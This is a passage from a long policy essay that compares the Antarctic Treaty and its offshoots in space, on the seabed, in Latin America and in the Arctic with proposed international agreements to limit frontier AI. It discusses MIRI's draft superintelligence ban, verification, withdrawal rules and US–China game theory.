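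Spending of this kind makes restraint harder because investors cannot get most of it back. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and earns $3 billion a year until its chips wear out after five years. It earns $15 billion and costs $15 billion in total, so a ban announced before construction costs the investors nothing. Once the centre is built, the $10 billion is already spent, so a ban would cost them the $2 billion a year that the centre earns above its running costs, or $10 billion over five years. They would lose less if they could use the chips for something legal.

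Other businesses would also lose money under a ban. Chipmakers build factories and power companies build plants because they expect data centres to keep buying from them. Businesses that have reorganised their work around an AI model would have to reorganise it again. All of these businesses know what they would lose and can tell their governments, while the people a ban would save from a future disaster do not know who they are. By contrast, the American companies that had studied the minerals convention had no Antarctic mines to defend, and they supported the convention without much enthusiasm.

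A treaty that shut down existing AI services would therefore be far harder to achieve than the Madrid Protocol. It would resemble closing the krill fishery altogether, which nobody has managed to do, but with vastly more money at stake.

### A ban on systems that nobody has built

A ban limited to systems that do not yet exist, such as the draft ban on superintelligence, would resemble the mining ban more closely. No one yet depends on superintelligence or earns money from it. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most of their data centres would remain useful. Rival governments do not know which of them would build superintelligence first, much as the Antarctic parties did not know whose sector held the oil. That uncertainty should make a deal easier now than after one country has succeeded.

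However, the comparison fails in several ways, including timing. OTA expected no Antarctic oil for three decades, but some AI developers hope to build superintelligence within a few years. If the $10 billion in the earlier example were three years away instead of thirty, the same one-in-ten chance would be worth about $750 million today, thirteen times as much. Investors have also already committed some money to data centres in the hope of much more capable systems, so they could lose money even if every current service continued.

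The world could also get its oil and metals elsewhere. If Antarctica stayed closed, a mining company could dig in Australia or Canada. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no other source of the benefits it expected, including new medicines and military power. It would also worry much more about cheating, because a state that secretly built superintelligence might gain power over all the others, while a secret oil well in Antarctica would have made its owner somewhat richer.

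An oil company would also have needed new platforms, ports and ships able to work among icebergs, and other states would have seen them. An AI developer could attempt superintelligence with the staff and data centres that already produce its commercial models. A ban on future systems would therefore leave developers with the means to break it, and would need the same inspections as a limit on training.

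The Madrid Protocol requires binding rules before any mining can begin, and a similar condition would suit such a ban well. An AI treaty could forbid systems above a certain level until its members had agreed on how to judge whether anyone could build them safely. Supporters of the technology would not have to give it up for ever, and the ban would stay in force even if negotiations went badly.

The exception for research would have to be much narrower than the one in Article 7. A geologist can map an ore deposit without mining it, but a laboratory that trained a superintelligent system to study it would have built what the treaty was meant to prevent. The exception could cover experiments on smaller models, with the training limit applying to both scientists and companies.

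## Copying the treaty in space, on the seabed, in Latin America and in the Arctic

The Madrid Protocol strengthened the Antarctic Treaty in Antarctica. Since 1960, governments have also tried to apply parts of the treaty elsewhere, with very mixed results.

*Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (Musto, 2019) finds that American officials at first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated measure. As the strongest nuclear power, the United States did not want to accept rules there that it might oppose elsewhere, and officials liked that the treaty seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks. But Argentina's delegation soon celebrated the nuclear provisions as precedents, and Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that the treaty was a precedent in disarmament and "the law of space". He added that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the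 treaty while still demanding arms control with inspections elsewhere.

A government might likewise accept a first AI agreement believing that it would lead to nothing further. Other governments would probably treat it as a precedent anyway, so officials who dislike inspections may resist even a small agreement.

### The Moon and Earth orbit

In September 1960 Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to outer space. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union refused to separate space from other disarmament questions and wanted the United States to give up its foreign bases with shorter-range missiles. It dropped this condition after the partial test ban of 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967.

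For the Moon and other celestial bodies, the Outer Space Treaty copies the Antarctic bans on military activity almost word for word, including the exception for soldiers doing research. It also guarantees freedom of scientific investigation (United Nations, 2002). Its rule on ownership is simpler than Antarctica's because no state had claimed any part of the Moon, so the treaty could forbid all claims without having to freeze existing ones.

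The United States also wanted the same open access on the Moon that it had won in Antarctica. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* explains that the Soviet Union objected on safety grounds and insisted on reciprocal visits arranged in advance. The Americans agreed because they thought it would be easy to spot anyone using safety as an excuse to keep inspectors out. Nobody has tested this, since no country has a station on the Moon.

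The rules for Earth orbit are much weaker. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there, but it allows conventional weapons and spy satellites, and it gives no right to inspect satellites. Neither superpower proposed such a right, and American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

The same governments set the rules for the Moon and for orbit in one treaty, so the contrast between those rules is unusually good evidence. At the time, neither superpower had anything to protect on the Moon, but both already depended on military satellites.

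In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The Johnson administration replied that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance. A useful system would need many bombs and a large supporting organisation, which would be very hard to hide. If the United States had an independent 10% chance of detecting each bomb, it would probably miss a single bomb but would have about a 96% chance of detecting at least one of thirty (1 − 0.9^30).

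A government that detected a weapon might also choose not to object to it. In November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, the US Secretary of Defense announced that the Soviet Union had tested an orbital missile. It was designed to approach the United States from the south, avoiding American radar, and to come down before completing an orbit. He argued that the tests did not break the treaty because the missile carried no nuclear warhead, did not complete an orbit and was still in development. State Department officials privately pointed out that the treaty's ban was not limited to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The Space Review attributes this mainly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that found a small breach of an AI training limit might similarly overlook it to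 protect a more important negotiation.

The assumption that one bomb would not matter is now much less safe. An earlier nuclear explosion in space damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Far more now depends on satellites, and a single nuclear weapon used against them could do enormous damage. In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, accused Russia of developing such a weapon.

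The Outer Space Treaty has always lacked robust means of checking for nuclear weapons in orbit, as Danagoulian (2025) notes. Nearly sixty years after it was agreed, governments are still looking for a way to add inspections. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) reviews options, including inspections at launch sites, radiation detectors and satellites that examine suspect objects up close. It says that no single method is likely to be enough and that renegotiating the treaty is an unlikely way forward.

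### The seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked it to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. President Nixon backed a ban on weapons of mass destruction there in March 1969, saying it would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

This time the Soviet Union wanted to follow the Antarctic Treaty. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, its draft would have demilitarised the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast and opened every installation to reciprocal inspection. The United States refused because it had equipment fixed to the ocean floor to listen for submarines, which it considered essential to its defence. It proposed to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and Musto reports that it presented this narrower ban as easier to enforce and enough to deal with the greatest threat. The 1971 treaty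 followed the American approach.

The American delegation also rejected the Moon's inspection rule for the seabed. No country claimed the Moon, but many claimed rights over the nearby ocean floor, where all sorts of legitimate work was going on. Under Article III, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), a state that suspects a breach has to go through several steps:

1. It observes the activity without interfering.
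2. If doubts remain, it consults the state responsible.
3. If that fails, it notifies the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on further checks, which can include an inspection if they agree to one.
4. As a last resort, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

A suspected state can therefore refuse an inspection. The main exception is an object whose owner nobody can identify, which a state that suspects a violation may inspect after inviting others to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union could each veto action by the Security Council.

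American officials defended these weak rules with much the same argument they had used about orbit. They said a nuclear installation on the seabed would be large and elaborate, and nobody would risk breaking the treaty for one or two weapons. Three review conferences between 1977 and 1989 judged the treaty effective. Their judgment is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because submarines could already carry nuclear missiles through the water above, which the treaty did not prevent.

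The seabed treaty includes a clause very like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. Under it, nothing in the seabed treaty supports or prejudices any state's position on coastal waters or the ocean floor. At the time, some countries claimed the sea up to 200 miles from their coasts, and without the clause, a rule that applied beyond twelve miles might have seemed to reject those claims.

### Latin America

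Latin American governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of countries where more than 200 million people lived. Musto writes that their diplomats dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as having denuclearised an area "of eternal snow". The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, shares little with the Antarctic Treaty beyond a nuclear ban.

Members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, keep their armies and bases. They promise not to test, make, acquire, store or deploy nuclear weapons, or to let anyone else do so on their territory. Nuclear power remains legal. The treaty also allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes under certain conditions, including advance notice of the place, date and expected force. The Antarctic Treaty bans such explosions.

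Inspection also had to work differently, because the sites were reactors and laboratories on members' own territory. The amended text, OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), requires each member to negotiate an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to declare every six months that nothing forbidden has happened on its territory. Members also set up their own agency, OPANAL, where each has one vote and decisions about the control system need a two-thirds majority. If one member suspects another of a violation, OPANAL's council can ask the IAEA for a special inspection.

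The treaty also forbids OPANAL's staff to disclose industrial secrets, and forbids anyone to pass a member's reports to outsiders without that member's consent.

Unlike in Antarctica, neighbouring states cannot send inspectors unannounced to look at whatever they like. Instead, professional inspectors regularly visit the important sites.

However, the members had no nuclear weapons to give up, which the treaty's preamble calls a "privileged situation". Even so, Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, did not fully join until 1994.

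### The Arctic

The idea of an Arctic version is as old as the Antarctic Treaty. An American editorial in late 1959 argued that an Arctic treaty would make it considerably harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to fire intercontinental missiles at each other. This was also the main obstacle to such a treaty, because the shortest routes between the two countries cross the Arctic and neither wanted to give them up.

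In *A Menu of Arctic Specific Confidence Building and Arms Control Measures*, MacDonald traces proposals from 1964 to 2012 to remove nuclear weapons from the Arctic and finds no substantial progress. The most prominent came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who called in Murmansk in 1987 for the North Pole to become "a pole of peace". His programme included a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe and limits on naval activity, along with cooperation on science, resources and the environment. The InterAction Council's *A Proposal for an Arctic Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* describes the Western reaction as doubtful about the military proposals and warmer towards the rest.

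Eight states set up the Arctic Council in 1996, and its founding declaration excludes military matters from its work. In 2008 the five states that border the Arctic Ocean, including the United States and Russia, said they saw "no need to develop a new comprehensive international legal regime" for the ocean.

Musto argues that the Antarctic model does not fit the Arctic, mainly because the region includes Russian and American territory and both countries have sent nuclear submarines through its waters for decades. Much of Russia's missile submarine fleet is based there. The law professor Michael Byers told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an agreement to make the Arctic nuclear-free is "probably the last thing we'll do before we totally denuclearize the planet" (openparliament.ca).

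MacDonald thinks the proposals failed partly because they skipped the steps that build trust. He would first revive the meetings of Arctic military leaders, which began in 2011 and 2012 and broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A code of military conduct would follow, and then limited arms control. One option is to set aside areas where missile submarines could patrol without other submarines hunting them, so that neither side would fear losing them in a surprise attack.

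Better relations would help but are unlikely to be enough. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms in the 1990s and still kept their missile submarines. They did cooperate on something nobody wanted to keep, the dangerous spent fuel of retired Soviet submarines, through a joint programme that began in 1996.

### How the copies compare

The table treats the Moon and Earth orbit separately because the Outer Space Treaty has such different rules for them.

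| Place | Situation at the time | Similar to Antarctica | Dropped or changed | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and other celestial bodies (1967) | Empty, unarmed and unclaimed | Bans on military activity, free research | Ban on all claims instead of a freeze | Reciprocal visits with notice |
| Earth orbit (1967) | Military satellites in use | Ban on nuclear weapons | Demilitarisation | No right to inspect satellites |
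| Seabed (1971) | Naval sensors in place, coastal claims in conflict | Ban on nuclear weapons, protection of legal positions | Demilitarisation | Observation, with closer inspection usually by agreement |
| Latin America (1967) | Inhabited countries without nuclear weapons | Ban on nuclear weapons | Demilitarisation, ban on peaceful nuclear explosions | Regular checks by the IAEA |
| Arctic | National territory and seas with nuclear forces present | No equivalent treaty | – | None |

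The Antarctic Treaty was copied most closely for the Moon, which was empty and unarmed. Latin America and the Arctic both include national territory where people live, but only Latin America got such a treaty. This suggests that existing weapons are a bigger obstacle than people or sovereignty, although the two regions also differ in other ways. The Latin American treaty did not require either superpower to withdraw its main nuclear forces from anywhere.

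Inspection became weaker wherever the superpowers had valuable equipment to protect. They accepted visits on the Moon, where they had no bases, but not to their satellites. On the seabed, they agreed only to observation from a distance. The exception was Latin America, where governments accepted regular inspection of a valuable industry, probably because they had no nuclear weapons to hide and the inspectors worked for an international agency.

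Military AI belongs near the Arctic end of this scale. Armed forces already use it, keep it on their own territory, and would lose something they value if it were banned. The record offers almost no support for an Antarctic-style ban.

A ban on superintelligence is a more hopeful case. Latin America is a better comparison for it than the Moon, even though, like the Moon ban, it would prohibit something nobody has built. The members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco gave up nuclear weapons, which none of them had, and kept a civilian nuclear industry that might one day have helped to make them. States that banned superintelligence would likewise keep their data centres and let inspectors check how companies used them.

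This comparison also has weaknesses. The IAEA was already ten years old when Latin American governments gave it the job of checking compliance with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and AI has no such agency. The treaty also bound countries that were far behind in nuclear technology, while an AI ban would have to bind the countries that lead in AI.

An AI treaty could not rely on the American argument that small breaches do not matter, because one secret superintelligent system could defeat the purpose of a ban. The treaty would therefore need stronger inspection than the superpowers accepted in orbit or on the seabed, even though they would be at least as anxious to protect their AI sites.

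### What a historical analogy can prove

These five cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the rules for the Moon, orbit and the seabed within a few years of one another, when both wanted arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. That shared interest may explain the agreements as much as the characteristics of the places do. There is no way to test whether the two countries would have reached the same agreement in 1967 if weapons had already been on the Moon.

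Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, cites Toby Ord's point that we cannot directly observe how history would have gone otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case. Hatz still defends such comparisons because several of their uses do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike.

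Historical precedents can supply concepts for governing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Precedents can also help identify risks. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's nuclear lead, so rivals may well reject an AI plan that preserves one country's lead. MacAskill's joint project, with its American majority, would run that risk.

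Past proposals can also make bold ideas easier to take seriously. The Antarctic Treaty does this by showing that rival powers have agreed to let inspectors go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, which refutes the claim that they would never accept such inspections. However, it provides very little evidence about whether they would accept them in data centres.

Comparisons can also mislead. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, says historical analogies tempt policymakers who face something new, and reports the objection that they distract from designing rules for what is unusual about AI. McNamara stresses two differences, the leading role of private companies and the ease of copying AI once somebody has developed it. Hatz adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. A ban on superintelligence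 resembles Tlatelolco until somebody builds a superintelligence, after which the Arctic would be the closer match.

Copying a whole treaty is much harder than borrowing one clause. The parts of the Antarctic Treaty support one another, and together they suited a continent with few people and almost nothing to disarm. A single clause can work elsewhere if it solves a problem that also exists there. The seabed negotiators left out demilitarisation and open inspection, but they still needed to protect conflicting legal positions, and a clause like Article IV did that.

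Hatz finds that several proposals for AI already combine functions from different institutions. An agreement could protect legal positions, as the Antarctic and seabed treaties do, and use international inspectors bound to secrecy, as Tlatelolco does. Its drafters would have to ask why governments originally accepted each clause. Protection of legal positions would carry over to AI fairly easily, because governments give up little by agreeing to it. Unannounced access to every site would not, because governments agreed to it in Antarctica, where they had very little to hide.

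## Who would have to sign an AI treaty, and how long it could last

Even a well-drafted AI treaty would fail if an essential state stayed out, or if the members could not change its limits as fast as the technology advanced. The Antarctic Treaty has two articles on membership and amendment and a third on the conduct of outsiders. Its negotiators were writing for a continent where little was likely to change quickly.

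### Twelve founders and a text that nobody has amended

Once the twelve signatories had ratified the Antarctic Treaty, Article XIII let any other member of the United Nations join without their consent. A state outside the UN needs an invitation that every Consultative Party agrees to. China, a Consultative Party, could therefore block an invitation to Taiwan. An AI treaty with the same rule would need another way to cover the island's chip factories.

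Under Article XII, the Consultative Parties can amend the treaty at any time if they all agree, and the change takes effect once they have all ratified it. Parties without a vote then have two years to ratify, and any that don't are deemed to have withdrawn. The parties have never used this procedure, preferring to add new agreements.

Since 23 June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, any Consultative Party has been able to call a review conference. The conference could adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties attending, including a majority of the Consultative Parties attending. If all 58 parties came, that would mean at least 30 votes, including at least 15 from Consultative Parties. But all 29 Consultative Parties would still have to ratify the amendment. If they had not all done so within two years, any party could give notice and leave two years after that.

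No party has ever asked for a conference. The treaty has no expiry date and no other withdrawal clause, so a state leaving by this route would have to wait at least four years after a conference ended.

Under Article X, each party undertakes to "exert appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter of the United Nations," so that no one, including states that never joined, acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. The article provides no penalties, and its reference to the Charter limits any use of force. In practice the parties have preferred to have outsiders join. India sent an expedition in the southern summer of 1981–82, before it belonged to the treaty. It joined in August 1983 and had a vote a month later.

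### The most detailed AI draft

The nearest AI counterpart is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its founder and its president argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each.

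Article I commits every party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely, potentially for decades. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The working limits apply to compute:

| Total calculations in training | Rule |
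|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that already exist | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's joint project would require approval. It is also lower than the compute used to train some older models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without a special exemption.

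The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because such methods would erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The restriction makes the draft much more intrusive than the Antarctic Treaty, which protects research.

Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose that number because 16 chips at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24. Small companies and universities could keep modest machines, but these would be too slow to exceed the main limit in any useful time.

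### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes all major decisions by consensus. They could admit others later. A technical body would track chips, approve training methods and propose new limits, and either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, attend conferences and suggest amendments, but the council could amend the text for everyone without their consent.

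Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who builds advanced AI and keeps the agreement flexible. Their argument about flexibility is strong. Amending the Antarctic Treaty requires 29 ratifications, while amending this agreement would require two governments to agree. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could even change a training limit immediately, although the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. But Malaysia's complaint about Antarctica would apply even more strongly here, since only two governments would decide.

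The council's consensus rule also weakens inspection. Both governments would have to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site where cheating is suspected. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could veto one of an American site, whereas neither can block an inspection in Antarctica. The draft partly compensates with continuous monitoring at declared sites and a right for both countries to gather their own intelligence, but the veto would still apply to the undeclared sites that worry them most.

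*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would instead create a council with fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority could approve an inspection, so no country would have a veto. But other countries could also outvote the United States and China together, which would make both less likely to sign.

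Taiwan would not formally join the treaty under the November draft. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan has declared itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party, and that international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. They suggest something similar for chips.

The draft treaty's commentary draws on many precedents, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical weapons ban, the American–Soviet missile treaties and the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap warships. It never cites the Antarctic Treaty, and it cites the Outer Space Treaty, which copied Antarctic rules for the Moon, only on amendment and withdrawal. The omission makes sense, because the draft's hardest tasks are to limit machines that people already own and to inspect a working industry, and the Antarctic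 parties did neither.

### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

Under the draft, members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Since so few factories make the chips, this would give most countries a strong incentive to join.

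Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions" against those who still refused. These would normally begin only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed, and could include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state taking such action would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

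This is the sharpest departure from Article X of the Antarctic Treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. A state that had not joined would also not have promised to accept a strike peacefully. If it had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centre could start the kind of war the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

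Scher and colleagues reply that such threats exist whether or not a treaty mentions them, and that stating the conditions openly makes misuse less likely. They cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those attacks show that governments will act this way against a weaker state, but they are little guide to what governments would do about Russia or about each other.

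A lasting agreement would probably need to offer more than access to chips to countries likely to stay out. India's quick admission to the Antarctic system suggests offering a council seat to countries that could otherwise build or supply a rival programme. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be early candidates because their companies make essential chip-making machines, materials or memory.

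### How the limits could end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but a member could leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a promise to disarm before leaving depends on the other members' ability to enforce it. They would have very little ability to enforce it against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as shutdown switches that each country could use on the other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft.

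A July 2026 workshop paper looks at the more hopeful case in which the limits have done their job. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and asks what should let them raise the cap. A good condition would meet four tests:

- It should track the actual danger, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper.
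- Everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- It should leave governments enough control that they are willing to sign.
- It should have worked in earlier treaties.

These tests conflict. A fixed date is clear, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies can use the wait to prepare to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government that weighed unemployment or military risk differently might not accept its verdict. Finke considers giving the panel a list of specific technical problems whose solution would provide a foundation for safe development, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

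Finke recommends a fixed period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for raising the cap after that period. If the organisation cannot agree, the cap should stay in place until the members adopt something else, to avoid what happened to the krill rule.

None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which runs from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. The survey does not include the Madrid Protocol, which requires binding rules before any mining. That requirement could be a partial model for raising the cap.

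Finke would also let members withdraw on four months' notice, much less than MIRI's twelve, because a non-member might suddenly acquire enough chips for a very large training run. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so with longer notice, an outsider might overtake members before they could leave. But a short period also helps a member that has secretly prepared to leave. Four months suits an agreement with poor control over chips, but twelve would be safer if members could reliably stop outsiders from getting them.

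### A game between two governments

These clauses matter only if the United States and China want to sign. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Other models of the race are less hopeful, including RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

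A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Its values are invented and do not come from Martin and Kelly. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each country, winning the race safely is worth 10, and losing it is worth −10. A catastrophe is worth −30 to each country. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. In each pair of numbers, the American result comes first.

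| United States | China | If the chance of catastrophe is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Races | Restrains | 6, −12 | −2, −16 |
| Restrains | Races | −12, 6 | −16, −2 |
| Races | Races | −3, −3 | −9, −9 |

At 10%, the United States does better by racing, whether China restrains itself (6 rather than 0) or races (−3 rather than −12). China faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and both end up worse off than if they had restrained themselves.

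When the chance of catastrophe is 30%, racing alone is worth −2, so neither country wants to race if the other holds back. But each still prefers racing to being left behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Either restraint or a race can last if both countries expect it. With these values, the situation becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe, *q*, passes 25%, because racing alone is worth 10 − 40*q*, which is then negative.

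A government that believes in the danger therefore also needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If it puts the probability of danger at 30%, it should hold back only if it is at least 78% confident that the other will too. At 50%, it needs only 33%. The required confidence is (1 − *q*)/(3*q*), where *q* is the probability of danger, so the more both sides fear the technology, the less trust they need. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

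Inspections can supply that confidence, and they can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 10% case, if inspectors catch a secret programme with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to race as well, cheating is worth 6 − 9*d*, which is negative if *d* is more than two-thirds. An inspection system that caught three in four secret programmes would therefore make an agreement worth keeping for governments that think a catastrophe fairly unlikely. Verification thus matters to Martin and Kelly's argument, and their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* holds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

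Several things could still break the agreement. If each government thinks its own developers are careful and the other's are reckless, both will see racing as the safer choice. Inspectors may find a violation too late to respond, or a third country may race. Private companies also own most of the systems and lobby the governments that would restrain them, so the two countries don't really act as single players.

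A country with a large lead will want a deal only at a higher risk of catastrophe than would persuade its rival. If the United States expected to win 80% of the time when both raced, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the race would be worth 2.4 to it and −8.4 to China. The United States would then prefer an open race to mutual restraint. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, the race would be worth −4.8 to it, and it would want a deal again.

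The superpowers needed little confidence in each other to sign the Antarctic Treaty, because a state that kept it while its rival secretly built a base on the ice would have lost very little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, but their fear of catastrophe would have to outweigh a fear of being cheated that is much greater than it was in Antarctica.

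### The case that the leverage is missing

Many observers doubt that either government is close to this point. Even Scher and colleagues, who proposed an agreement, wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough to stop and that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. That potential gives each government a reason to fear the others' success, even though it can also make a treaty look like giving up strength for nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles because the missiles were powerful, so AI's power does not by itself rule out a treaty. The harder question is what a government could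 offer or threaten to get others to agree to one.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. On this view, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to get an agreement that restrains both countries. American control over advanced chips makes this threat plausible. That control could also lead China to depend less on foreign chips, after which the threat would weaken each year.

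Salib's point about second place affects how a limit should work. If both countries slowed down at the same rate, the United States would keep its lead, which Finke puts at around seven months. A ceiling below what both can already build would treat them more equally. MIRI's draft sets such a ceiling, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. Even so, the United States would keep any better models it had trained before the agreement began.

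The Antarctic negotiators had less need for threats because the Soviet Union wanted a recognised place in Antarctica, and the United States could offer one by inviting it to the talks. China already has a place in AI, so an American offer would have to include something China lacks, such as access to better chips under inspection. Many American officials would regard that as helping a rival.

### The politics of late 2026

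Political interest in a slowdown grew quickly in the second half of 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of rival companies joined the calls for restraint. In a September commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin links the change to a series of incidents and to researchers' warnings about AI that improves itself. He also explains why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

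The companies' commitments are evidence that industry would not unite against a limit. They are a poor substitute for a limit, because the companies still have the same incentives to race and competition law restricts what competitors can agree about holding back products. A White House document from the same period is only "morally binding", so breaking it would bring criticism but no legal penalty, whereas the Antarctic Treaty is legally binding despite its loose wording.

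The two governments were also talking. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting, and Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House. The dialogue that followed resembles the first of six stages that Scher and colleagues sketch as one possible route to the agreement they propose. In that stage, the leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the two countries open secure lines of communication, tell each other about their data centres in confidence and give notice of major training runs. They accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance.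 The early steps could become the side issue that Manheim warns about if the later ones never follow.

China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. China presents it partly as a way to give developing countries a fairer share of the technology. It could bring in many governments that the American-led testing network leaves out. But a limit on advanced AI needs both the United States and China in the same agreement, just as the Antarctic Treaty needed the Soviet Union. Separate organisations could make that harder.

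### What can change in nineteen months

The Antarctic Treaty took almost nineteen months to go from signature to entry into force. AI could change a great deal in that time, whereas little happened in Antarctica while the treaty was pending.

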